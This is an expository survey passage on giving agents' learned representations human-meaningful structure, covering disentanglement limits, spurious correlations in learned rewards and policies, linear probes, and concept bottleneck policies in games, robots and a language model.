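# Using human feedback, metadata and domain knowledge to make an agent's learned representations meaningful

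## What an agent's representation is, and why it need not make sense to people

An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions. Today it is usually a neural network, a program with a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit data. Between observing and acting, the network computes an internal description of its situation, called a representation. This is normally a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Ordinary training pushes the network towards good actions but doesn't specify what the numbers in the vector should mean. They may not match anything a person would name, which makes the agent hard to understand and correct, and hard to trust in an unfamiliar setting. Research, much of it in robotics, tries to give these numbers meaning by using human knowledge in training. That knowledge can be labels for named concepts, judgements of which situations are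 alike, records of where people look, descriptions of the task, or general facts about the physical world.

### A robot, a mug and a laptop

A recurring example in this literature is a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a table on which someone has left a laptop. The person wants the mug kept upright and well away from the laptop, but rarely says so in advance.

The state of this small world is everything that is true of it at a given moment. The robot has no direct access to the state and works from observations such as camera images and the angles of its joints. Its encoder is the part of the network that turns those observations into the representation. A feature is one measurable quantity in the representation: the distance from the mug to the laptop, say, or the tilt of the mug. The policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does, and the reward is a number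 that expresses how good a state is. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a common form in which the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the vector of features in state $s$, and each weight in $\theta$ expresses how much one feature matters to the person. The reward for a trajectory (a sequence of states) is the sum of the rewards for its states. A robot can go wrong because of bad weights, which more feedback may fix, or because of bad features. If $\phi$ contains nothing that varies with the distance to the laptop, no choice of weights will make the robot keep the coffee away from it.

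Agents learn in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a reward specified by a designer, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the network learns to reproduce the person's action for each observation. The network also copies the person's mistakes. Bobu and Peng (2022) point out in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that errors compound once the robot drifts from the demonstrated path. Reward learning treats demonstrations, corrections or choices between trajectories as evidence about a reward that exists only in the person's head. The robot estimates that reward and looks for a policy that scores well on it. This can carry over better to new situations, but it needs a lot of data and an assumption about how people produce their feedback.

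In all three cases the human input concerns behaviour, and whatever features the network forms are a by-product. Behaviour is a poor guide to features. Merker and colleagues describe a person who demonstrates the mug task while concentrating on keeping the cup upright, so that the arm passes the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy to show it. In the researchers' model, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i \beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(\tau))$, where $\theta_i$ is the true importance of feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the care with which the person attended to it. Because only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ enters the formula, indifference ($\theta_i$ near zero) and inattention ($\beta_i$ near zero) produce the same demonstrations, and the data cannot separate them. The robot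 in this example starts with a list of the right features and only has to weigh them, which is easier than having to learn the features as well.

### Why unlabelled data leaves the features open

Suppose instead that the robot starts with only a large set of unlabelled images of the table. Two independent factors produce the images: the distance from mug to laptop, $z_1$, and the tilt of the mug, $z_2$. We rescale both so that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A person would like an encoder that puts distance in one coordinate and tilt in the other, which researchers call a disentangled representation.

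Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the squared distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, since $u^2+v^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2$, so the pair $(u,v)$ has the same density, and its coordinates are also independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Any process that turns $(z_1,z_2)$ into a picture can be adapted to take $(u,v)$ instead, by first rotating it back, and it will draw the same picture.

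A method that uses only the pictures thus has no basis for choosing distance and tilt over $u$ and $v$. The difference is large for a person, because moving the mug one unit away from the laptop without tilting it raises both $u$ and $v$ by about 0.71, and people have no everyday word for what either one measures. Someone who wanted to tell the robot "stay further from the laptop" would have no single quantity to adjust.

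*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible transformations $f$ that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but mix them completely, meaning that almost everywhere, every coordinate of $f(z)$ changes when any single factor changes. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to $z$ is therefore entangled with respect to $f(z)$, even though $z$ and $f(z)$ generate the same observations. The theorem covers the normal distribution and also distributions that a rotation would alter, such as the uniform distribution on a square, where other transformations mix the factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the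 impossibility holds even with infinitely many observations, whereas simple methods that learn from labels do find the right answer with that much data.

Under the theorem, a network trained without labels can still learn a representation that is not entangled. Real scenes have structure that arbitrary mathematical worlds lack, and a given network may happen to favour the solution a person would want. But any such success depends on an assumption built into the method and on the data happening to fit it.

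To test how often this luck held in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven image data sets, with 50 random starting points (seeds) for each setting. The choice of training objective explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. The study found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, repeated the experiment with over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusion. Both studies tested the methods available at the time, mostly on toy images.

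The 2018 study named three remedies: letting the learner interact with its world, giving it weak labels (for instance, which images share some factor), and using the order of events in time. An agent already acts on its world and observes events in order, and recent theory has made use of both. Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, consider an object with a mass and an electric charge. One experiment measures its weight, which depends only on mass. Another measures the force on it in an electric field, which depends only on charge. If the learner can run each experiment alone and both together, every representation that meets their definition of minimality keeps mass and charge apart. Without the charge-only experiment, only mass is guaranteed to be isolated, because a representation that stores mass and "mass plus charge"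 explains the results as well as one that stores mass and charge. The features an agent can separate therefore depend on what it can do. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning. It compares how the world changes under the agent's actions with how it changes otherwise, to isolate the variables that the agent can control independently.

Neither approach supplies names or units. In the mass-and-charge example, a vector holding the square of the mass and twice the charge qualifies just as well as one holding the mass and charge themselves.

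*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) gives a different kind of guarantee, the first of its kind for reinforcement learning. The agent practises many different skills without external reward, while its encoder learns to tell which skill was in use from the change in its features. The proof assumes, among other things, that the skills point in enough directions to span the state space, that changes of state spread evenly over all directions, that each change identifies one skill, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Under those conditions, the learned features match the true ones up to a linear transformation. Because a 45-degree rotation is a linear transformation, the pair $(u,v)$ satisfies the theorem as well as distance and tilt do. Choosing the axes that a person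 would recognise therefore requires information beyond what the theorem provides.

### Spurious correlations

The rotation problem arises because data says too little. Training data can also mislead. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right behaviour in training without causing it, and so fails elsewhere. An early example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. As *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts, agents could confuse running to the right with getting the coin. (An agent trained on Pong, similarly, can come to track its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.)

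Learned rewards have the same weakness. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories to train a reward for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. On comparisons held back for testing, the learned reward scored the better trajectory higher 97.6% of the time. A robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth predicted the preferences as well as the actual distance did. The signed difference keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test trajectories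 had the same bias. The gap was wider on two other tasks, with success rates of 10% against 83% for reaching a target and 1% against 97% for scratching an itch.

The problem persists even with larger models and data sets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a robot model pretrained on large collections of demonstrations, using two sets of demonstrations on a real arm. Each set had its own camera viewpoint, object and instruction. When they gave the second set's instruction from the first set's viewpoint, the arm carried out the first set's task. It succeeded in 20% of trials with such new pairings.

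They calculate how strong the false link should be. For two sets with no overlap, the normalised mutual information between what matters (object, instruction) and what does not (viewpoint) is $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the sum of the variety within each set, measured as entropy in bits. With one object and one viewpoint per set, $C$ is 0 and the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. With two equally common objects and two equally common viewpoints in each set, varying independently, $C$ is 4 and the normalised mutual information falls to one half. On the real arm, adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints removed the shortcut and raised success to 75%. But the wrong kind of variety can make matters worse. In simulation, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint cut one model's success in new pairings to zero.

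Choosing the data carefully helps in other cases too. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot pulling books from a shelf had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, and it often did so even when another book was stacked on top. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the training set using an estimate of each demonstration's influence.

Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning also form links between meaningless cues and actions. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code is useful. In some runs, the factual questions carried a meaningless tag resembling a web-index entry. Later adding that tag to school mathematics problems raised the share on which the agent called web search from 0.9% to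 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so a check of final answers would have missed the effect. The link formed only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. Code-related tags on the mathematics problems had little effect, apparently because the agent made little progress on those problems. If this pattern holds more widely, learning to use a tool well does not protect an agent from forming such links.

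*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) surveys shortcuts in imitation learning, including a driving policy that learns from the speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped. It concludes that each has needed its own fix, and that the only general remedy, asking the expert for fresh input while the robot acts, is resource-intensive. In the system the paper studies, part of the network could reproduce a term of its training target exactly by copying its own input, a kind of shortcut that more data cannot remove.

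### A formal goal

If neither unlabelled experience nor feedback on behaviour reliably yields the features people have in mind, one can make those features the target. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, set out four things that a good representation should offer:

- It captures every aspect of the task that matters to the person.
- It leaves out aspects that do not matter.
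- It takes the person little time and effort to teach.
- It lends itself to explanation, so that people can see what the robot has learned.

They then define a score for how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ matches a person's representation $\phi_H$, and state the goal as finding the $\phi_R$ with the highest score:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \left\lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\right\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

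The robot and the person watch the same sequence of states $s$ through different senses, so they have separate observations, $o_R$ and $o_H$. The matrix $F$ is a linear map that expresses each human feature as a weighted sum of the numbers in the robot's representation. The first term measures the error that remains with the best such map. It is zero when the person's features are fully recoverable, which is the completeness requirement. The last term is $\lambda$ times the count of numbers in the robot's representation, which discourages irrelevant ones. $F$ must be linear to keep teaching easy, since a simple map needs few labelled examples and an arbitrarily complicated one could need a great many. Explainability has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes little extra effort once the map is easy to learn, because the robot can then show people examples together with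 its estimate of their features.

Suppose the person cares only about distance and tilt, scaled as before, and average the error over states instead of summing it. A robot that encodes both scores $-2\lambda$. If it also encodes the brightness of the wall, its score falls to $-3\lambda$. If it encodes only distance, it scores $-1-\lambda$, because it can do no better than guess the average tilt. Raw camera images contain information about both features, but they score badly on both terms because they consist of thousands of numbers and no linear function turns pixels into distances. The penalty $\lambda$ should not exceed 1, because above that the robot can raise its score by discarding a feature that the person wants.

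The rotated pair $(u,v)$ also scores $-2\lambda$, the same as distance and tilt themselves, because $F$ can undo the rotation. The objective therefore requires only that a person's features be easy to recover from the representation as a whole. No single number in the representation has to correspond to one of those features, and the policy doesn't have to act on them. This is a weaker standard than being meaningful in the full sense, which requires that the representation's features correspond to quantities people recognise and that the agent use them accordingly.

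*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly classifies the ways a feature set can fall short. It can be incomplete, contain irrelevant features, or be at the wrong level of abstraction, as when the robot tracks the distance to the laptop but the person meant all electronic devices.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can read a person's representation, $\phi_H$, directly. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe how cognitive scientists typically treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from behaviour, such as judgements of how similar two things are. Robot designers face the same problem. Every method that uses human knowledge replaces $\phi_H$ with a proxy, such as a label, a comparison, a glance or a sentence, and inherits that proxy's errors. Bobu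 and colleagues say they have no practical way to solve their own optimisation problem. It is useful as a standard for judging methods that approximate it.

### The linear probe

The map $F$ is similar to a linear probe, which researchers commonly use to test whether a quantity can be read from a representation that has already formed. The researcher freezes the encoder, runs it on observations where the quantity's true value is known, and fits a linear model that predicts this value from the representation. The researcher then measures the model's accuracy on new observations. Reizinger and colleagues check their theorem in much the same way, fitting a linear map between the learned features and the true ones, which they get from a simulator.

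$F$ is linear because a powerful probe could work out the distance to the laptop from raw pixels by itself, and we would then learn little about the encoder from the probe's success. Bobu and colleagues cite Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's 2017 work on linear probes among their reasons for this choice.

A good probe score shows that a quantity can be recovered from the representation, but not that any single coordinate equals it or that the policy uses it. A probe for distance succeeds perfectly on the rotated representation, even though each coordinate mixes distance with another quantity, as in $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt2$. Similarly, a robot arm's representation might contain the instruction, and a probe would find it there, even if the camera viewpoint decides the arm's actions.

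### What people can supply

Types of human input differ in how directly they describe features and how much effort they take. Bobu and Peng observe that demonstrations show how to do a task but convey what matters only implicitly. Asking people for a feature's numerical value in one state after another is direct but burdensome, and people are imprecise at it. Feature traces, in which a person guides the robot from states where a feature is strong to states where it is weak, have yielded better rewards with far less effort. Bobu and colleagues also consider rankings, natural language and gaze promising, and they think better structure unavoidably requires some extra human effort.

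| Kind of input | What the person supplies | When | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and preferences | Example trajectories, or choices between them | Before or during training | High if they alone must reveal the features |
| Concept labels | The value of a named concept in a given observation | Before or during training | High; grows with concepts and observations |
| Feature traces | A guided path from "strong" to "weak" for one feature | When a feature is missing | Moderate; a few paths per feature |
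| Corrections in words | A sentence about what the robot got wrong | After watching it act | Low per correction |
| Similarity queries | Which two of three items are most alike | Usually before task training | Low per answer; adds up over many |
| Gaze and marked regions | Where the person looks, or an outlined part of an image | During a demonstration, or afterwards | Low for gaze, given an eye tracker; higher for marking |
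| Descriptions and explanations | Text on what a scene contains or why an action is right | Alongside the training data | Moderate; some writing per example |
| Task metadata | Information about the task, such as its written description | Once per task | Low; often exists already |
| Domain knowledge | General facts, such as physical regularities, built into training | Once, at design time | Expert time, but no labelling of examples |

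## Policies that act through human-labelled concepts

The most direct way to give an agent's features meaning is to choose them in advance. A designer lists the concepts that matter for a task, such as the distance from a mug to a laptop, arranges for them to be labelled, and builds the policy to act only on these concepts. Researchers call this layer of labelled concepts a concept bottleneck. A person can read the concepts to see how the agent has interpreted its situation, and can overwrite a wrong value to change what the agent does.

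### How the bottleneck works and how to train it

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write such a policy as

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the observation into a list of concept values, and $f$ turns those values into an action. In the mug task, $g$ might take a camera image and output a distance of 60 centimetres and a tilt of 5 degrees. If glare caused an error and the true distance is 10 centimetres, a person can replace the 60 with 10, and $f$ will choose the action it would have chosen had $g$ been right. This is an intervention, which means setting a feature to a chosen value by hand and observing how behaviour changes. Intervening in this way can only repair mistakes in $g$, so correcting the distance won't help if $f$ never learned to steer away from laptops.

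Training has to produce good actions and accurate concepts, so the usual objective adds two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_C\, L^{C}(\theta)$$

The reinforcement learning loss $L^{\text{RL}}$ trains the policy to get more reward. The concept loss $L^C$ measures the gap between the predicted concepts and their labels, for example by mean squared error when the concept is a quantity like distance. The weight $\lambda_C$ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to reward.

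The concept loss determines the choice of axes, which unlabelled data leaves open. In the mug example, the rotated pair $(u,v)$ mixes distance and tilt. If the two units output $u$ and $v$ but their labels are the distance $z_1$ and the tilt, each unit has a mean squared error of $(1-1/\sqrt2)^2 + 1/2 \approx 0.59$. Units that output distance and tilt have zero error.

When a designer minimises both losses together, however, the reward also reshapes the concepts. Suppose a concept's correct value is $c$, but the policy would earn more if the unit output $c+\delta$, because the extra $\delta$ carries some useful fact that nobody labelled. If both losses are squared errors, the unit minimises $(\hat c - c - \delta)^2 + \lambda_C(\hat c - c)^2$ and settles at

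$$\hat c = c + \frac{\delta}{1+\lambda_C}$$

With $\lambda_C = 1$, half of the distortion remains, and with $\lambda_C = 9$, a tenth does. Researchers call such extra information leakage. Ye and colleagues point out that joint training also needs a concept label for every state the agent meets in training, often millions of them.

The alternative is to train $g$ on a fixed set of labelled observations, freeze it, and then train $f$ by reinforcement learning. The reward can no longer distort the concepts, but any errors $g$ still makes remain in the input to $f$. Doing this only once works badly, because an untrained agent rarely gets far from its starting point, and labels collected there may not cover the situations that a skilled agent reaches. Ye and colleagues therefore repeat the process in rounds. In each round, they collect states with the current policy, obtain labels for some of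 them, update $g$, freeze it, and train $f$. In harder environments, $f$ could get stuck in behaviour learned in the early rounds, so in the last round they also train a new $f$ from scratch, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

### From bird photographs to games of tag

The method comes from image classification. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trace the basic idea to work from 2009 and credit the first systematic study to Koh and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck classifier might predict a bird's attributes, such as wing colour, and then identify the species from those attributes alone. These classifiers were about as accurate as standard networks. Concept bottlenecks reached reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023, at first in games with several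 agents.

In one of these studies, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of two, three or five robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. The attackers swept in from the left, swept in from the right, or moved at random. The defenders' bottleneck held five kinds of concept:

- whether an opponent was within tagging range
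- which strategy the attackers were following
- which opponent to pursue
- the relative orientation of each opponent
- the relative position of each opponent

Experts chose the concepts, but an oracle rather than a person labelled the observations during training. The oracle was a function with access to the true state of the game. In a separate test, it also corrected every wrong concept at every time step. The table gives the defenders' win rates.

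| Setting | No concepts | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

In simulation the bottleneck helped a great deal and had no downside, but the conditions were favourable. The concepts were designed to be sufficient for the game, and the observations were already lists of positions and velocities instead of images. The network without concepts was also a weak baseline. It had settled into driving in circles while tagging constantly, whatever the attackers did. That routine happened to keep working on real robots, which explains why the network without concepts beat the uncorrected bottleneck there.

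The last row is the best evidence for intervention. Real robots move differently from simulated ones, and the concept predictor's mean squared error rose from 0.10 to 3.48 for orientation and from 0.11 to 0.81 for position. Correcting the concepts raised the same policy's wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games. The part of the network that chose actions had evidently learned to play well, and nearly all the harm to performance came from errors in its inputs. However, the corrections came from an oracle that fixed every concept perfectly at every step, which a human supervisor probably could not do.

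Correcting only some concepts gave mixed results. On the real robots, correcting orientation and position alone raised the win rate to 0.80. Also correcting range and target, but not strategy, lowered it to 0.60, apparently because those corrections made the strategy predictions worse. In simulation, correcting only orientation and position gave a win rate of 0.78, slightly below the policy's 0.83 without corrections.

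Zabounidis and colleagues also tested the concepts by forcing them to chosen values, and the agents' behaviour changed in line with the concepts' names. When they set the strategy concept to "left", the defenders moved left to intercept. Setting the range concept to "within range" made the robots much more likely to tag, and giving two defenders the same target lowered their win rate.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

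Tag has few enough concepts for an expert to list them all, but video games have many objects whose relations matter more than their individual properties. Delfosse and colleagues built agents for such games, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), with two bottlenecks in a row. An extractor first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour. Functions written by people then compute relations between objects, such as the horizontal distance from one to another, and the policy chooses an action from those relations. The human input is mostly a list of formulas, which people write once, and nobody has to label individual frames.

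The policy starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning and is then converted into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow to the chosen action. In a skiing game, for example, the agent turned right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Experts can prune the agent by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions that the game doesn't require.

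The pruned agents had higher average scores than ordinary deep agents on seven of nine Atari games, including Seaquest (2,411 against 837) and Pong (17.5 against 16.4). Delfosse and colleagues describe their agents as at least on par on every game, but on Boxing they scored 69.0 against the deep agents' 90.3. An unguided version scored 97.1 on Boxing, so the guidance may have removed something useful.

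The comparison is a poor measure of how much a bottleneck reduces performance. The SCoBots received object positions straight from the game's memory, whereas the deep agents worked from pixels. On Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents also received extra rewards. The deep agents were sometimes weak, too. On Kangaroo they scored 790, while the same algorithm scored 13,297 on an older version of the game with different settings. The reliance on game memory may matter less than expected. A neural version of the SCoBots, trained with 5% of objects missing and random errors in the positions, scored noticeably lower only on Kangaroo.

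The more important result concerns Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The decision tree of an unpruned SCoBot largely ignored the ball, which an agent should watch, and instead tested the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. This happened because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle was arguably the more reliable signal.

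To check this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and so did the deep agents, which had learned the same shortcut. Nobody had noticed the shortcut in the deep agents. The standard tool for explaining them, a map of which pixels influence the action, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing sensibly.

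The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent, and it scored about the same as before in the ordinary game (17.5, against 17.2 without guidance). This fix is hard to apply to a deep agent, which has no single "opponent" input to delete.

The bottleneck did not prevent the shortcut. Every concept in the faulty agent was accurate and clearly named, including the position of the opponent's paddle. The bottleneck gave people a policy they could read and a list of concepts they could delete from. Someone still had to look at the tree, realise that the rule was odd, and know enough about Pong to choose the right concept to delete.

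Named concepts also made it easier for the researchers to define new rewards. Agents playing Kangaroo tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more reward than climbing up to rescue the baby kangaroo. When the researchers added a reward for progress towards the baby, the guided agents completed the level every time. In the skiing game, a reward based on the distance to the next pair of flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

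### Letting information bypass the concepts

A strict bottleneck fails if the list of concepts is incomplete. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained the two-against-two tag policy without the orientation and position concepts, its win rate in simulation dropped from 0.83 to 0.23. Their soft variant addresses this with a residual, a set of unlabelled numbers $r(s)$ that reaches the action-choosing part of the network alongside the concepts:

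$$\pi(s) = f\big(g(s),\, r(s)\big)$$

A mathematical step during training removes much of the correlation between the residual and the concepts, so that the residual does not just duplicate them. With the same reduced list of concepts, the residual raised the average win rate to 0.51, but training became erratic. Some runs nearly matched the full bottleneck, while others did far worse. In five-against-five games, the soft variant had a win rate of 0.32, no better than the network without concepts.

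A bypass reduces people's control over the policy. Nobody can correct the residual, because nobody knows what its numbers mean, and Zabounidis and colleagues expect interventions to become less effective as it grows. On the real robots, correcting the soft policy's concepts took it from 2 wins in 20 games to none. This fits their expectation, but the soft policy also lacked the two concepts that mattered most, and that alone could explain the failure. When the researchers corrected only the soft policy's three kinds of concept in the strict bottleneck, the strict policy did not improve either (0.20, against 0.25 with no corrections).

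Some designs choose the action without taking the predicted concepts as input. In *HiMaCon* (2025), a method for robot imitation learning, a shared network computes an internal vector $h$, from which one branch predicts concepts and another predicts the action. (These concepts come from unlabelled data, not from people.) The concept loss is then purely an auxiliary loss, an extra objective that shapes the representation. It may well help the network learn, but overwriting a predicted concept cannot change the action, because the action branch never receives it. As with a linear probe, accurate concept predictions do not prove that the policy uses the concepts. A Pong agent built this way could predict the ball's position perfectly while its action branch relied on the opponent's paddle instead.

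Even when a policy acts through its concepts, intervening on a unit tests only whether the policy uses that unit, not whether the unit means what its name says. In two papers, the policies clearly depended on their concept units. *Prism* (2026) gave agents for the board game Go a bottleneck of numbered concepts, and replacing the active concept with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), holding any one of three discovered concepts at 0 or 1 cut a combat team's win rate from 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.70, over ten games per setting.

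How much a correction helps also varies with the task and with which concepts the designer included. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrected about half the concepts, picked at random, in deliberately undertrained policies. Selecting the policy's concepts for their relevance to decisions gave 87% more reward after correction than the next best selection method in a grid-world task, but only 0.5% more in Boxing.

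### Concept bottlenecks in language models

The largest concept bottleneck so far is in a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output layer, a concept module rewrites the network's internal vector as a sum of three parts:

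$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, combines vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts. The second, $\hat u$, does the same for about three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. Because the output layer is linear, each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one prediction.

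People could not have labelled more than a trillion words of text by hand, so other language models invented the concepts and a trained annotator applied them. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted the words typical of each concept. The machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This supports the choice of names, but not the accuracy of every individual label. To limit leakage, training followed Koh and colleagues by initially feeding forward the true labels instead of the model's predictions. This was then gradually phased out.

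To test how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small shift in how performance improves with computing power, and no penalty that grows with scale. The full-size model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against a mean of 57.8% for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap is weak evidence of the module's effect. After tuning to follow instructions, the model scored 33.6% on a different set of tests, against 45.4% for five comparable models, which is a wider gap.

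These results are for a soft bottleneck, which keeps a residual alongside the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual in small-scale tests but restored it because the model lost too much capability. They calculate that concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores before instruction tuning, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it does not measure how much of an answer passes through labelled ones.

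Control was harder than attribution. After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the text by adding a concept's vector to the internal state. The text became less fluent, and for roughly a third of concepts the corresponding unit never became active, however large the added vector. Training had not included such interventions, so the model had not learned to respond to them. The researchers then added short training phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for expressing them. Over the whole second stage of training, the presence of the target concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and text quality from 0.97 to 1.06, both on scales from 0 to 2. The combined score of 1.15 is about the same as the earlier model's score when the concept was simply named in the prompt (1.16).

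An outside test of Steerling-8B was discouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave the model descriptions of patients and asked which ones needed urgent care. It missed 85 of the 132 urgent cases written by physicians and caught 47. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting fixed 17 of the misses but broke 25 of the correct answers. Changing random concepts did about as well, fixing 26 and breaking 29. The best setting switched the hazard concepts off, although their association with hazards would suggest switching them on.

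The test has limits. Basu and colleagues chose concepts by how their activity differed between caught and missed cases, and did not have a clinician correct the concepts that were wrong. They describe the concept library as medical, but Madsen and colleagues count only 8% of it as medical. They also published in March 2026, five months before the account of the steering phases, and a later version of Steerling-8B might respond better. Still, the tag robots had three advantages that Steerling-8B lacks. A few concepts captured everything their policy needed, the corrections were exact, and no information could bypass the concepts.

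Designers can also add a bottleneck to a model that is already trained. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In models that handle both images and text, most of these features were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and the concepts that users wanted were often missing. The researchers removed the least useful features and added a small bottleneck for a user's own list of concepts. This improved their measure of interpretability by 32.1% and their measure of steerability by 14.5%.

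None of this work concerns language models acting as agents, for instance by browsing the web or running code over many steps. Madsen and colleagues mention monitoring and correcting an agent's decisions through its concepts, but only as a future possibility. No one seems to have published a measurement yet of how much performance such an agent loses with a concept bottleneck.

### Concept bottlenecks in robots

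In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a concept bottleneck to choose skills for a real robot in four household tasks, including putting away fruit and snacks and making hand-brewed coffee. A language model proposed the concepts, such as whether a door is open, and a vision-language model labelled whether each one held in each training image. The researchers used these labels to train a small layer on top of a fixed image encoder, and then a decision tree that picks the next skill from the concept values. Some tasks depend on what the robot has just done, so the tree can also use the concepts from the previous step.

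Wen and colleagues report that their method had the highest overall completion rates of those they compared, which included a vision-language model that chose skills directly. The advantage was clearest on the more complex tasks. The bottleneck therefore did not visibly reduce performance at the level of skill selection. In case studies, they could correct a wrong choice of skill by changing one concept value, without retraining.

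However, the tree selects only the next skill. Separate controllers turn "pick up the cup" into arm movements, and the concepts do not explain or constrain those movements. Concept bottlenecks seem to be very rare, if they exist at all, inside large pretrained models that generate robot motion directly, such as the π0 model that confused camera viewpoint with task.

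## Choosing the concepts and paying for the labels

Joint training of a concept bottleneck needs labels for every state the agent encounters. In a video game these labels are available automatically, because the program that draws a door also stores whether it is open. A robot in a real kitchen has no such record, so someone has to label the images. To reduce the work, a designer can label fewer states, use another model to do the labelling, or use fewer concepts.

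### Labelling a few hundred states

LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues that trains concepts and policy in alternating rounds, starts from a fixed annotation budget, the number of states that an annotator may label. It splits the budget evenly over the rounds, each of which has four steps:

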